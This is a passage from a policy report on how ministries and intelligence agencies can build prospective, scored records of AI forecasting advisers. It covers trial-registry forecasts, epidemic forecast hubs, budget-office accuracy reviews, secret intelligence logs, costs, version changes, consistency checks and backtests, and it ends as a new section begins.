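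Field experiments come closer to what a minister needs to know, because they measure the effect of a real policy assigned at random. An adviser can forecast that effect from the plan alone, before the researchers publish it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested six AI models this way on 1,459 questions from 36 economics papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models read the registered plans and could not search the web.

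Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. If half the people in a job-training trial find work, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 21 papers released from May 2026 onward, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about 2.7 percentage points in such a trial.

| Forecast for the 21 papers | Average squared error |
|---|---|
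| Always no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's skill against the better baseline was about 39 per cent. Some of the remaining error came from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could have predicted. The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

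Human forecasters have done less well at judging their own uncertainty. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. The two studies used different questions, so they can't show whether AI now beats experts at this task.

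Vivalt's study is a careful backtest that relies on the model developers' stated knowledge cutoffs. Leakage probably doesn't explain the outcome, because every model still beat the average-effect baseline after Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those that model had forecast best. Selection is a bigger worry. About nine in ten of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans dropped out, mostly because Vivalt could not match them to a published result. Trials with detailed plans may also be easier to forecast.

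Earlier studies found that weaker models misjudged the size of experimental effects. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that GPT-4, asked to answer as a sample of Americans would, produced effects that correlated strongly with the real ones in 70 survey experiments but were too large. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models imitate 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. The models matched individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

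Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. That prompt made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. A ministry that tests a policy on a simulated public therefore has to validate the simulation against experiments rather than an opinion poll.

A ministry could use trial registries to build a prospective record of an AI adviser's forecasts. Economists post many of their trial plans publicly before they have results, so the adviser could forecast the result of each relevant trial when its plan appears, and the ministry could seal the forecast until the paper is published. The ministry would also have to register how it will treat trials whose design changes or whose results are never published. Such a record would be the best available test of causal forecasts for programmes like job training and cash grants. It would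 be a weaker test of forecasts about a national stimulus, which changes prices and wages for everyone, including any trial's comparison group.

### Epidemic forecast hubs

Public health agencies already keep prospective records on a large scale. In a forecast hub, research teams submit forecasts of the same figures in the same format every week, and the organisers score and combine them into a joint forecast called an ensemble. The COVID-19 hub run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers hospital admissions in 52 states and territories up to three weeks ahead. According to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, the ensemble in the CDC's flu hub ranked among the top forecasts every year, but no single type of model was consistently best.

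A hub has also shown how misleading a backtest can be. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes forecasting programs and improves them by trial and error. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, the system's COVID-19 forecasts had an average error 11 per cent lower than the CDC ensemble's.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced nearly all of this lead to leakage. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the latest number that live teams see is often wrong, but Google's test used the corrected numbers. The two forecasts were equally accurate where the latest figure later changed by 1 per cent or less, but Google's error was 31 per cent lower where it changed by more than a quarter.

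Google then entered a revised version in the live hubs for 2025–26, and it ranked first for all three diseases it covered. This is much better evidence than the backtest, and it shows that AI-written models can outperform the best human teams over a season. It doesn't confirm the earlier figure of 11 per cent, because the new version combines several models instead of picking one. Bracher and Funk also caution that rankings can change a lot from one season to the next.

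Hubs score each forecast against what happened, regardless of what governments did in the meantime. This is reasonable for three-week forecasts, since a new policy takes time to affect hospital admissions. For longer periods, American modellers run the Scenario Modeling Hub, in which teams project what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a given level of vaccination. Evaluators can score those projections fairly only if events are close to one of the scenarios.

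### Budget offices

Budget offices forecast years ahead, and governments usually change taxes and spending before the outcomes are known. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) deals with this by stating that its projections assume tax and spending laws generally stay the same, and by dating the policies they include. Its early 2026 projections, for example, reflect trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and budget laws as of 14 January 2026.

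CBO also publishes assessments of its own accuracy. Its *Economic Forecasting Record* (2025) compares CBO forecasts going back as far as 1976 with those of the president's administration and two surveys of outside forecasters. These comparisons provide a long record with baselines, which a new AI adviser lacks.

To assess its budget projections for 2025, CBO adjusted them for laws passed after it had made them. It did not adjust them for major changes that the administration made without new legislation, such as tariffs, because the effects of such changes can be hard to separate from others. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (CBO, 2026) therefore counts the resulting revenue as projection error, but it also shows CBO's accuracy with and without customs duties.

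The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must by law base its forecasts on the government's current policies and may not consider alternatives. It publishes regular evaluations of its forecasts, which separate the effect of later policy changes from other causes of error.

Both offices' adjustments depend on estimates that nobody can check directly. Suppose an office forecasts a deficit of $1,800 billion, the legislature then passes a tax cut, and the deficit comes to $2,000 billion. If the office estimates that the tax cut cost $150 billion, it will report that its forecast was $50 billion too low, but if the tax cut actually cost $250 billion, the forecast was $50 billion too high. A ministry that adjusts an AI adviser's forecasts for later policies should therefore get the estimate of each policy's effect from someone other than the adviser's supplier, and register it before the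 outcome is known.

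## Applying the standard in intelligence analysis

Two Canadian researchers have scored more than 1,500 intelligence forecasts, though many officials have concluded that nobody could score such work. Intelligence forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than the ones budget offices publish, because agencies keep most of them secret. Much of what the agencies want to know is also what other governments are trying to hide.

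### The Canadian forecasts

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat advises senior Canadian officials on events abroad. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports written by 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division from March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability, such as 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely", which appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the division later judged whether the predicted events had happened.

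| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts scored | 1,514 |

The scores cover 39 per cent of the judgements. Most of the rest were explanations, conditional forecasts, or forecasts too vague to express as a probability or to check against what happened.

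The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.240 if every forecast had simply been the overall frequency of the predicted events, and 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts that had unclear outcomes or no numerical probability, using rough estimates for the missing values, the score worsened only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

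These results may still overstate the analysts' skill because of how they worded their forecasts. Suppose an analyst writes about 100 possible wars, each with a 5 per cent chance. Half the forecasts give war a 5 per cent chance, and half give continued peace a 95 per cent chance. About half of the 100 statements will come true, so a forecaster who gives each statement a 50 per cent chance, the overall frequency, scores 0.25. The analyst scores 0.0475, with an AUC of 0.95, without being able to tell which wars are more likely. The Canadian forecasts also mix the two kinds of wording, and their AUC was 0.94.

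Mandel and Barnes compared the analysts with the experts in Tetlock's study, who had answered different questions. A better baseline would be a forecaster who always expects things to stay as they are. The AUC was still 0.91 for the forecasts that expert coders had marked as harder, which is some evidence that easy questions don't fully explain the analysts' accuracy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and found the reports' key judgements no less accurate than the rest.

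The researchers also used the log to develop a correction that made the forecasts more extreme. It changed 7.5 out of 10 to 9, for example, and cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But it also changed 9 out of 10 to certainty, which carries an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if the forecast is wrong. The researchers tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, and they advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting it.

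The division produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year. At that rate, collecting the 441 independent questions needed to detect a Brier difference of 0.02 would take two years, or longer where forecasts share a cause.

### From "likely" to a number

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report had meant about 30 per cent. Kennedy took the phrase to mean the odds were good.

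Intelligence agencies now define their probability terms with numerical ranges. The American ranges below come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. The British ranges come from the "probability yardstick" of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
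|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The simplest way to score a probability word is to use the middle of its range, which for the American "likely" is 67.5 per cent. If analysts' real estimates are spread evenly across that range, this worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.005. The lost precision matters more to the reader, who can't tell an estimate of 56 per cent from one of 79 per cent, or a 1 per cent chance of an attack from a 5 per cent chance.

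The conversion from verbal terms to percentages also has to be registered along with the forecasts, since the definitions change. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, used an older American scale with seven evenly spaced terms, where "very unlikely" meant about 21 per cent. The middle of today's range for that term is 12.5 per cent.

An AI system can avoid the problem by logging a number with every forecast. A contributor to The Cipher Brief suggests asking an AI system how likely an event is and comparing its answer with the analysts' view. When the contributor asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, it answered "Possible (30–50%)". That answer may start a useful argument, but nobody could score it because it gives a range with no deadline.

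American analysts also state their confidence, meaning how good they think their evidence is. A 50 per cent forecast could rest on thorough reporting or on almost none. ODNI forbids analysts to put likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that stated confidence without explaining it. The Brier score does not measure confidence, but evaluators can test it using a log that keeps every revision, because low-confidence forecasts should change more when new information arrives.

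### A tournament and a classified market

The US intelligence forecasting tournament, won by Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project, is the best evidence that skill at forecasting intelligence questions exists and lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years of the tournament, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. The same people tended to stay ahead. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in teams were all associated with better scores.

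People often say that superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to classified information by 30 per cent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a misconception. The figure comes from comparing the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market for intelligence staff, and part of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined rather than from the forecasters themselves.

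That market ran on a classified network. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with ordinary intelligence reports by posting 99 forecasts from 41 reports as questions on the market. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so experienced analysts who had not traded on the market read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate than the reports, as measured by these estimates.

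*Too soon to tell*, a reply, disputes this. The readers had also given their own forecasts, which were as accurate as the market's, and marginally better after they had read the reports. The numbers they assigned to the reports correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so the readers may have partly read their own opinions into the text. The objection is serious because the whole comparison depends on those numbers. It would not have arisen if the original analysts had recorded a figure when they wrote.

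### The case for keeping score

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer two of the usual objections to scoring intelligence estimates. The first is that no single probability can be right or wrong. They reply that agencies would score many estimates together. The second is that every intelligence question is unique. They reply that scoring is meant to measure the analysts, not the events, and that if questions did repeat, agencies could use past frequencies and would need less judgement.

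The cost of scoring judgements is a weaker objection to the standard than it sounds. In 1969 Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, estimated that scoring nearly 20 years of national estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by checking one judgement a day each. At 250 working days a year, they would check only 20,000 in 20 years, so the job needs five people, which is still inexpensive. AI systems may write far more judgements, but an agency can score a random sample.

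Some officials fear that scores would be used against their staff, but agencies are already judged by whichever failures reach the news. Congress held hearings after the Arab Spring of 2011, which hardly anyone had foreseen, and the agencies had no figures on how often they had been right about the region. AI now faces the same kind of judgement. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan a response. The report was false and AI had helped to produce it, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). This is alarming, but one case can't show whether AI-assisted reports are wrong more often than others, which would require a record of how often each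 kind is wrong.

Without such a count, agencies tend to swing between missing threats and raising false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame an agency for one mistake and later for the other. A supplier could respond to a missed attack by making its system warn more often. The system would then catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, and an agency would need a full log to tell whether it had become any better at distinguishing real threats from false ones.

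### Why reviewing the prose is not enough

American agencies evaluate their reports mainly on how analysts wrote them. ODNI requires reviewers to check, among other things, whether a report describes its sources, explains its uncertainties and considers alternatives. The criteria also include accuracy, for which ODNI instructs analysts to make the best judgement the available information allows.

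Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many intelligence staff prefer critical review to measuring accuracy. They warn that experts in other complex fields who rely on critical review alone often learn the wrong lessons. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suggest that some accepted practices may make analysis worse, since agencies adopted them without systematic tests.

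Language models make the problem more pressing because they are very good at producing text with caveats, alternatives and orderly reasoning. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a June 2026 article in a CIA journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Defense One reports that the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will also compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. If one model writes the draft and a similar one checks it, a good mark is weak evidence that the judgement is true. In medicine, a randomised trial can show that an impressive accuracy score was misleading. Intelligence agencies seldom have anything comparable, so a record of outcomes matters more to them.

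### Facts that stay hidden

Many intelligence estimates concern the present. In 2007 US agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, which was either true or false when they wrote it. Analysts can log such an estimate like any other, but they may wait decades to learn whether it was right, or never find out. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that claims about what a leader thinks can rarely be verified. In *How to track and share forecasting performance*, van Gelder (2019) reports a related complaint that too much is lost when intelligence problems are turned into questions that can be resolved, though he still finds the case for scoring compelling.

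An analyst can sometimes replace a claim about a hidden fact with a prediction of something visible that would follow from it. "The leader has decided to resume enrichment" might become "inspectors will report new enrichment before 1 July". If inspectors report none, the leader may still have decided to resume, so the log should keep both statements and mark the first as unresolved.

A forecast can also affect whether anyone learns the outcome. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 ships. It gives 20 of them a 60 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts and the rest 1 per cent, and the navy searches only the 20. If 12 have parts on board, the system looks perfectly calibrated. But if 3 per cent of the other 980 also carry parts, the system has missed about 29 ships and nobody will know. A random search of 200 of those ships would find parts on about six, compared with the two implied by the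 system's forecasts. Navies can't search ships at will, but customs officers in friendly ports could check some.

Whoever rules on the answer should not rely on the system's own later reports, or it would be marking its own work.

### Opponents who deceive

A foreign government may well try to fool an intelligence agency, and can choose when to do it, whereas a patient doesn't try to fool a readmission model. In the Second World War, the double agent Juan Pujol, known as Garbo, gained the trust of German intelligence partly by sending true reports that were harmless or arrived too late to use. In June 1944 he used that trust to persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion.

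A long run of good forecasts is weaker evidence in intelligence analysis than in a hospital, because the system may do much worse when someone has a reason to deceive it. Suppose its average score is 0.08 on 190 questions where nobody has such a reason and 0.60 on ten where somebody does. Its overall score is still a respectable 0.106. The agency should mark beforehand the questions on which an opponent would gain from misleading the system, and report those results separately. There will usually be too few of these questions for a firm conclusion, so the agency should also test the system with planted false documents.

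Secrecy has a bearing on this as well. If opponents could read the log, they would learn which deceptions had worked.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning that prompts a successful response gets a worse score, as does a medical prediction that leads to successful treatment. Suppose an AI system gives a 60 per cent chance that a neighbouring country will seize a border post within a month, and the government sends troops, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. The system's expected Brier score is now 0.34, while a forecast of 10 per cent from the start would have an expected score of 0.09. Warnings therefore score best when they fail to prevent the event. In early 2022 the United States warned publicly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and those warnings would score very well because Russia invaded anyway.

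Voiding every warning that led to action would remove the most important warnings from the scoring. It would also give forecasters an excuse for false alarms, since they could say the warning scared the enemy off. Three rules help with these problems.

- The system also forecasts early signs that the response can't yet have changed, such as whether satellite images taken by Friday will show field hospitals near the border.
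- When the government acts, the system registers a new forecast that takes the action into account. The log scores this one normally.
- Someone outside the agency decides whether the action could have prevented the event, and does so before the month is over. The original warning then goes into a separate table.

Captured documents or defectors may later reveal whether the neighbour had planned an attack. Until then, the separate table should be published as a list of warnings of unknown quality.

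### Surprises too rare to score

Coups and surprise attacks happen too rarely for analysts to score forecasts of each kind separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a dated log is still useful, because it shows whether the agency had thought of an event before it happened, and how early.

Checking whether an event appeared on a list of scenarios written in advance was a better test when people wrote the lists. An AI system can produce 10,000 scenarios in an afternoon, and almost anything that happens will resemble one of them. The agency should therefore ask every system and every team of analysts for a list of the same length, say the 50 surprises that most deserve attention this year, and compare how many of the year's shocks each list contains.

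### What agencies have said about their AI

In the April 2026 speech that announced the AI coworkers, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The coworkers are due in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director, John Ratcliffe, said in the middle of the year that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

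The general rules for evaluating these systems are public. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* calls for minimum guidelines on evaluating the performance of AI models that the agencies build or buy. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, keep testing for unexpected changes in performance, and enter each model in a central registry. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

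These rules are sensible, and the registry would supply the model versions that a prediction record needs. But the testing rules let each agency decide what counts as good performance, and they include no instruction to compare forecasts with outcomes. In the reported remarks, Ellis gave no accuracy figures for the CIA's systems and didn't say what the first AI-generated report was about, whether it contained forecasts or how anyone had checked it. The public therefore can't judge whether that report was any good.

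### How to keep a secret record

The Canadian study already contains the main parts of a workable design, in which the numbers stay inside the agency and outsiders rule on the outcomes. AI makes the logging easier. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts using AI tools can keep a searchable, auditable log of the hypotheses and doubts that a finished report leaves out. The Canadian design lacks protection against an agency that edits its log or shows only the good parts.

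| Part of the record | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, model versions and source documents | The agency and an independent custodian | The same day |
| One combined fingerprint (hash) of the day's entries | Everyone | Every day |
| Rulings on outcomes | The custodian and the agency | As questions resolve |
| Scores by broad subject | The legislature's intelligence committee | Every year |
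| Scores on a shared pool of public questions | Everyone | After they resolve |
| The entries themselves | Everyone | On declassification |

The agency should publish one fingerprint every day, even when there are no entries, because foreign governments could infer from a burst of separate fingerprints that a crisis had begun.

The custodian could be an inspector general or a national audit office with cleared staff, but it must not report to the head of analysis or have a stake in the AI supplier. The custodian draws the sample of reports to score and appoints the people who rule on outcomes, who should not see the probabilities. In the Canadian study, the two experts agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both coded, so a third person is needed to settle disagreements. The custodian also compares the log with the reports that reached ministers, because an agency could otherwise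 keep several logs and submit the most flattering one.

Outsiders have to trust the custodian until the entries are opened, perhaps 25 years later, when the fingerprints will show whether anyone has altered them. The AI system will be out of use long before then, so the delayed release discourages the agency from tampering but doesn't help anyone choose a system. That choice has to rest on the yearly scores. These should combine small categories, since a row with three forecasts about one country could reveal what the agency was watching.

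An agency can compare its AI system with its analysts and outside forecasters by having them all answer the same few hundred questions from a shared public pool, on topics such as elections, sanctions or ceasefires. The agency should download the whole pool, so that its choice of questions doesn't reveal its interests, and keep its answers sealed until the questions resolve. It can also run the system twice on each question, once with only public material and once with secret reports added. The difference between the scores estimates how much the secret reports improve the forecasts.

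Systems that predict well on public questions may not do so on secret ones, where the evidence is thinner and somebody may be lying. The custodian can check by ranking the same systems on both sets. If the rankings differ, the agency should choose by the secret ranking, provided the secret set contains enough resolved questions to tell the systems apart.

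## What a record costs, and what to use while it matures

A prospective record takes money to build and months or years to fill. The health ministry in the flu example can estimate both before it commits. To detect a difference of 0.02 in Brier score between its adviser and a rival, it needs about 1,235 scored questions, and it has to register about 1,340 because some will turn out to be void.

### A budget for 1,235 questions

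Prices are available for most of the work, though some are old or come from a single source. Metaculus has paid writers $25 per forecasting question, on top of a fee for an accompanying essay, so a carefully written question may cost more. In a fall 2025 survey of bot makers, the top bots cost about $1.40 a question to run and weaker ones about $0.50. Bosse and colleagues report that ruling on a question by hand, with AI help, took 13 minutes on average and up to 55 for the hardest. A job advert on Hirebase listed pay of $105 to $140 an hour for forecasters.

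The budget below uses these figures. The staff wages, the half-hour per human forecast and the share of disputed questions are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,340 questions at $25 | $33,500 |
| Model runs | 2 systems, 1,340 forecasts each at $1.40 | $3,752 |
| Rulings | 2 people, 1,340 questions each, 13 minutes a question at $60 an hour | $34,840 |
| Disputes | A third person spends an hour on each of 134 questions, at $60 | $8,040 |
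| Human panel | 10 forecasters, 100 questions each, 30 minutes a question at $120 an hour | $60,000 |
| Record keeper | Half of a $100,000 salary for one year | $50,000 |
| Total | | $190,132 |

This comes to about $154 per scored question. Model runs make up only 2 per cent of the total, so a third system would add less than $2,000. Most of the money goes on people and questions, and ministries facing similar decisions could share both.

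The panel answers only a sample of the questions, as Metaculus's paid Pros do. Having all ten members answer all 1,340 questions would cost $804,000. With a sample of 100, the ministry can reliably detect a difference in Brier score between the panel and the adviser only if it is about 0.04 or more. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* expects 8 to 10 hours a month from its paid forecasters, and at that rate each panellist's 50 hours of work would take five or six months. A ministry whose statisticians already forecast admissions can use their figures as the baseline and skip the panel.

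AI could take over most of the rulings. The three AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used disagreed on 8.7 per cent of questions. If people ruled only on those and on a random tenth of the rest, the cost of rulings would fall to about $6,000. But the agents can all make the same mistake. They were wrong about whether the United States would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because they relied on news searches and the answer was in a database they could not easily query. A ministry can reduce this risk by taking outcomes directly from its own data.

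Hospitals pay much less per prediction. They use a readmission model to answer the same question about every patient, and their records already contain most of the outcomes.

### Waiting for answers

The time needed to build a record is often a bigger obstacle than the money. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the Good Judgment Project resolved about 500 questions in four years. At that pace, the ministry's 1,235 questions would take about ten years. Metaculus scored 297 questions in a four-month season in spring 2026, and at that pace they would take about 17 months.

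Few AI systems stay the same for 17 months. Suppose the supplier replaces the adviser every four months, and in January 2027 version 1 forecasts whether surgical waiting lists will shrink within a year. By the time the question resolves in January 2028 and the ministry learns how well version 1 forecast, the supplier has moved on to version 4.

Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, makes the same complaint in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He says a resolved record shows that a method "was good ten months ago", which few customers care about now. In an early example, a simple bot built on GPT-4o came 4th in Metaculus's tournament in the third quarter of 2024. Wilson and Bash report that it came 17th the next quarter and 44th, second to last, the quarter after that. Its forecasts may have been no worse than before, since better rivals would also have lowered its rank.

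Buyers can't assume that each new version is better. When Metaculus ran 65 model set-ups with the same prompt in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at the same "high" setting. The confidence intervals overlap, so the newer model may not have been worse, but the result is no evidence that it was better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models did better on average but varied widely within each release period. It advises hospitals to freeze the version they use and test again before upgrading.

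### Whose record is it?

What a buyer can infer from a record depends on what the keeper attaches it to.

| Record attached to | What a buyer can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How well it forecasts with a standard prompt | How far the supplier's prompts, searches and averaging help or harm |
| The whole system, in one fixed version | How well that product answers similar questions | How well the next version will do |
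| The supplier | Whether its products have usually been good and its reporting honest | How good any one product is |

Records for models on their own have become less informative as developers have built more around them. Metaculus enters bots that use a single standard prompt. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The ministry should therefore keep a record for the whole system and treat any change of model, prompt or search tool as a new version. A supplier's good history is a reason to expect the next version to be good, and perhaps to test it for less time, but some updates will still fail.

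The ministry can also link one version's record to the next version's. On the day an update arrives, both versions forecast every open question using the same information. With 500 open questions, that makes 1,000 forecasts, which cost about $1,400 at $1.40 each. As the questions resolve, the ministry learns how much the update changed accuracy, and can still use the old version's long record for comparison. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available on that day.

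### Consistency checks

Some evidence about an adviser, such as whether its probabilities are consistent, is available before any outcomes are known. Suppose the adviser gives a 60 per cent chance that flu will fill more than 1,200 beds and, asked separately, a 60 per cent chance that it won't. If it had to bet at those odds, someone could sell it a bet on each side for 60 cents each, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 20 cents.

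Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how badly models broke ten rules of probability, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. One rule concerns conditional forecasts. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a severe strain, and an 80 per cent chance that beds will run out if it comes, the chance of both must be 40 per cent. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so the models that broke it most tended to be the least accurate. But on questions written from news articles, violations of the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent had a correlation of −0.36, so models that broke it more tended to be more accurate. Stronger models tend to be more consistent and more accurate,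 so part of any correlation reflects general ability.

These models are now old, but two studies from 2026 also found a link between consistency and accuracy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances of next-day share price movements. Their rankings of the models by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. FutureSearch compared nine AI agents on 1,430 questions and found a correlation of 0.85, though with so few agents the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97.

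FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, used a looser kind of check. An agent might give an 8 per cent chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7 per cent chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers are consistent with the laws of probability, but they implausibly imply that Austria is very likely to be the target if there is an invasion. A reviewing model found and corrected such cases, and the company measured how far it had to move each agent's forecasts. This measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. It is less independent of forecasting skill than a logical rule, because it depends on the reviewing model's estimates of what is plausible.

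Consistency is still a poor reason to trust a system. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly consistent. They also found that irrelevant details in a prompt could make a model ten times less consistent. Adding a news headline made forecasts less consistent too, so a supplier could improve its consistency score by giving the system less news.

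A supplier could also adjust its forecasts afterwards to make them consistent with one another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried two ways of making a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts perfectly consistent. Adjusting them mathematically improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent, and having a language model reconcile them made it 4.0 per cent worse. A model the researchers had trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3 per cent, although some inconsistency remained.

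The ministry should therefore use these checks to find faults. A system that contradicts itself about flu beds needs repair before anyone acts on its numbers, but one that passes may still be wrong about the flu. Passing checks on simple rules means little, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handle them reliably. FutureSearch recommends consistency as the best available signal for forecasts decades ahead, and it may be, but the evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. Nobody yet knows whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over decades.

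### Short-deadline questions

Real outcomes can also arrive quickly if questions have short deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute puts a new ForecastBench entry on its preliminary board once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the main board after 50 days. It says these early rankings are stable. But the preliminary board leaves out market questions. Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, which a buyer who read only the ten-day results would have missed.

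Forecasts with short deadlines quickly expose broken data feeds, confused units and overconfidence under current conditions. They are less useful for judging predictions of slow changes, such as the effect of staff shortages on waiting lists. The blogger niplav analysed forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and PredictionBook and found that those made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than those made shortly before. A good score at one week is therefore a poor guide to the score to expect at one year.

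Some forecasting habits also help only on questions with short deadlines. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never happens within three months. A system that has learned to expect delay will do well on three-month questions, but it may go wrong when the deadline is three years away and the institution has had time to act.

The ministry can ask the same question with several deadlines. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues use eight deadlines for each standard dataset question, from seven days to ten years. The early results give the ministry something to act on, and the later ones show whether the systems that did best at a month also did best at a year.

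### Backtests for choosing between versions

A clean backtest is most useful for comparing two versions of a system, because the results arrive within hours. Schwarz says FutureSearch evaluated Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its set of 1,417 past questions can detect a Brier difference of 0.004. With the standard deviation of 0.15 that the ministry assumed, that many questions would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.011 or more. Similar systems give similar forecasts, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy.

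However, each new model has a later knowledge cutoff, so testers have to keep replacing old questions with recent ones. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes FutureSearch's newer set of 1,907 questions. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on it. FutureSearch's checks found no leak, but it treats the result as provisional because the model's cutoff was closest to the questions' dates. This kind of test can't measure a current model's skill at ten-year forecasts, because the model was trained on text about the decade in question.

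A backtest also can't establish how well the chosen version will perform in live use, as Murphy acknowledges of his own. FutureSearch says in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it did most of its development on resolved questions but treats live tournaments as "the test of record".

### Rejecting, admitting and withdrawing systems

The ministry can combine these tests in three stages, each with a different decision attached.

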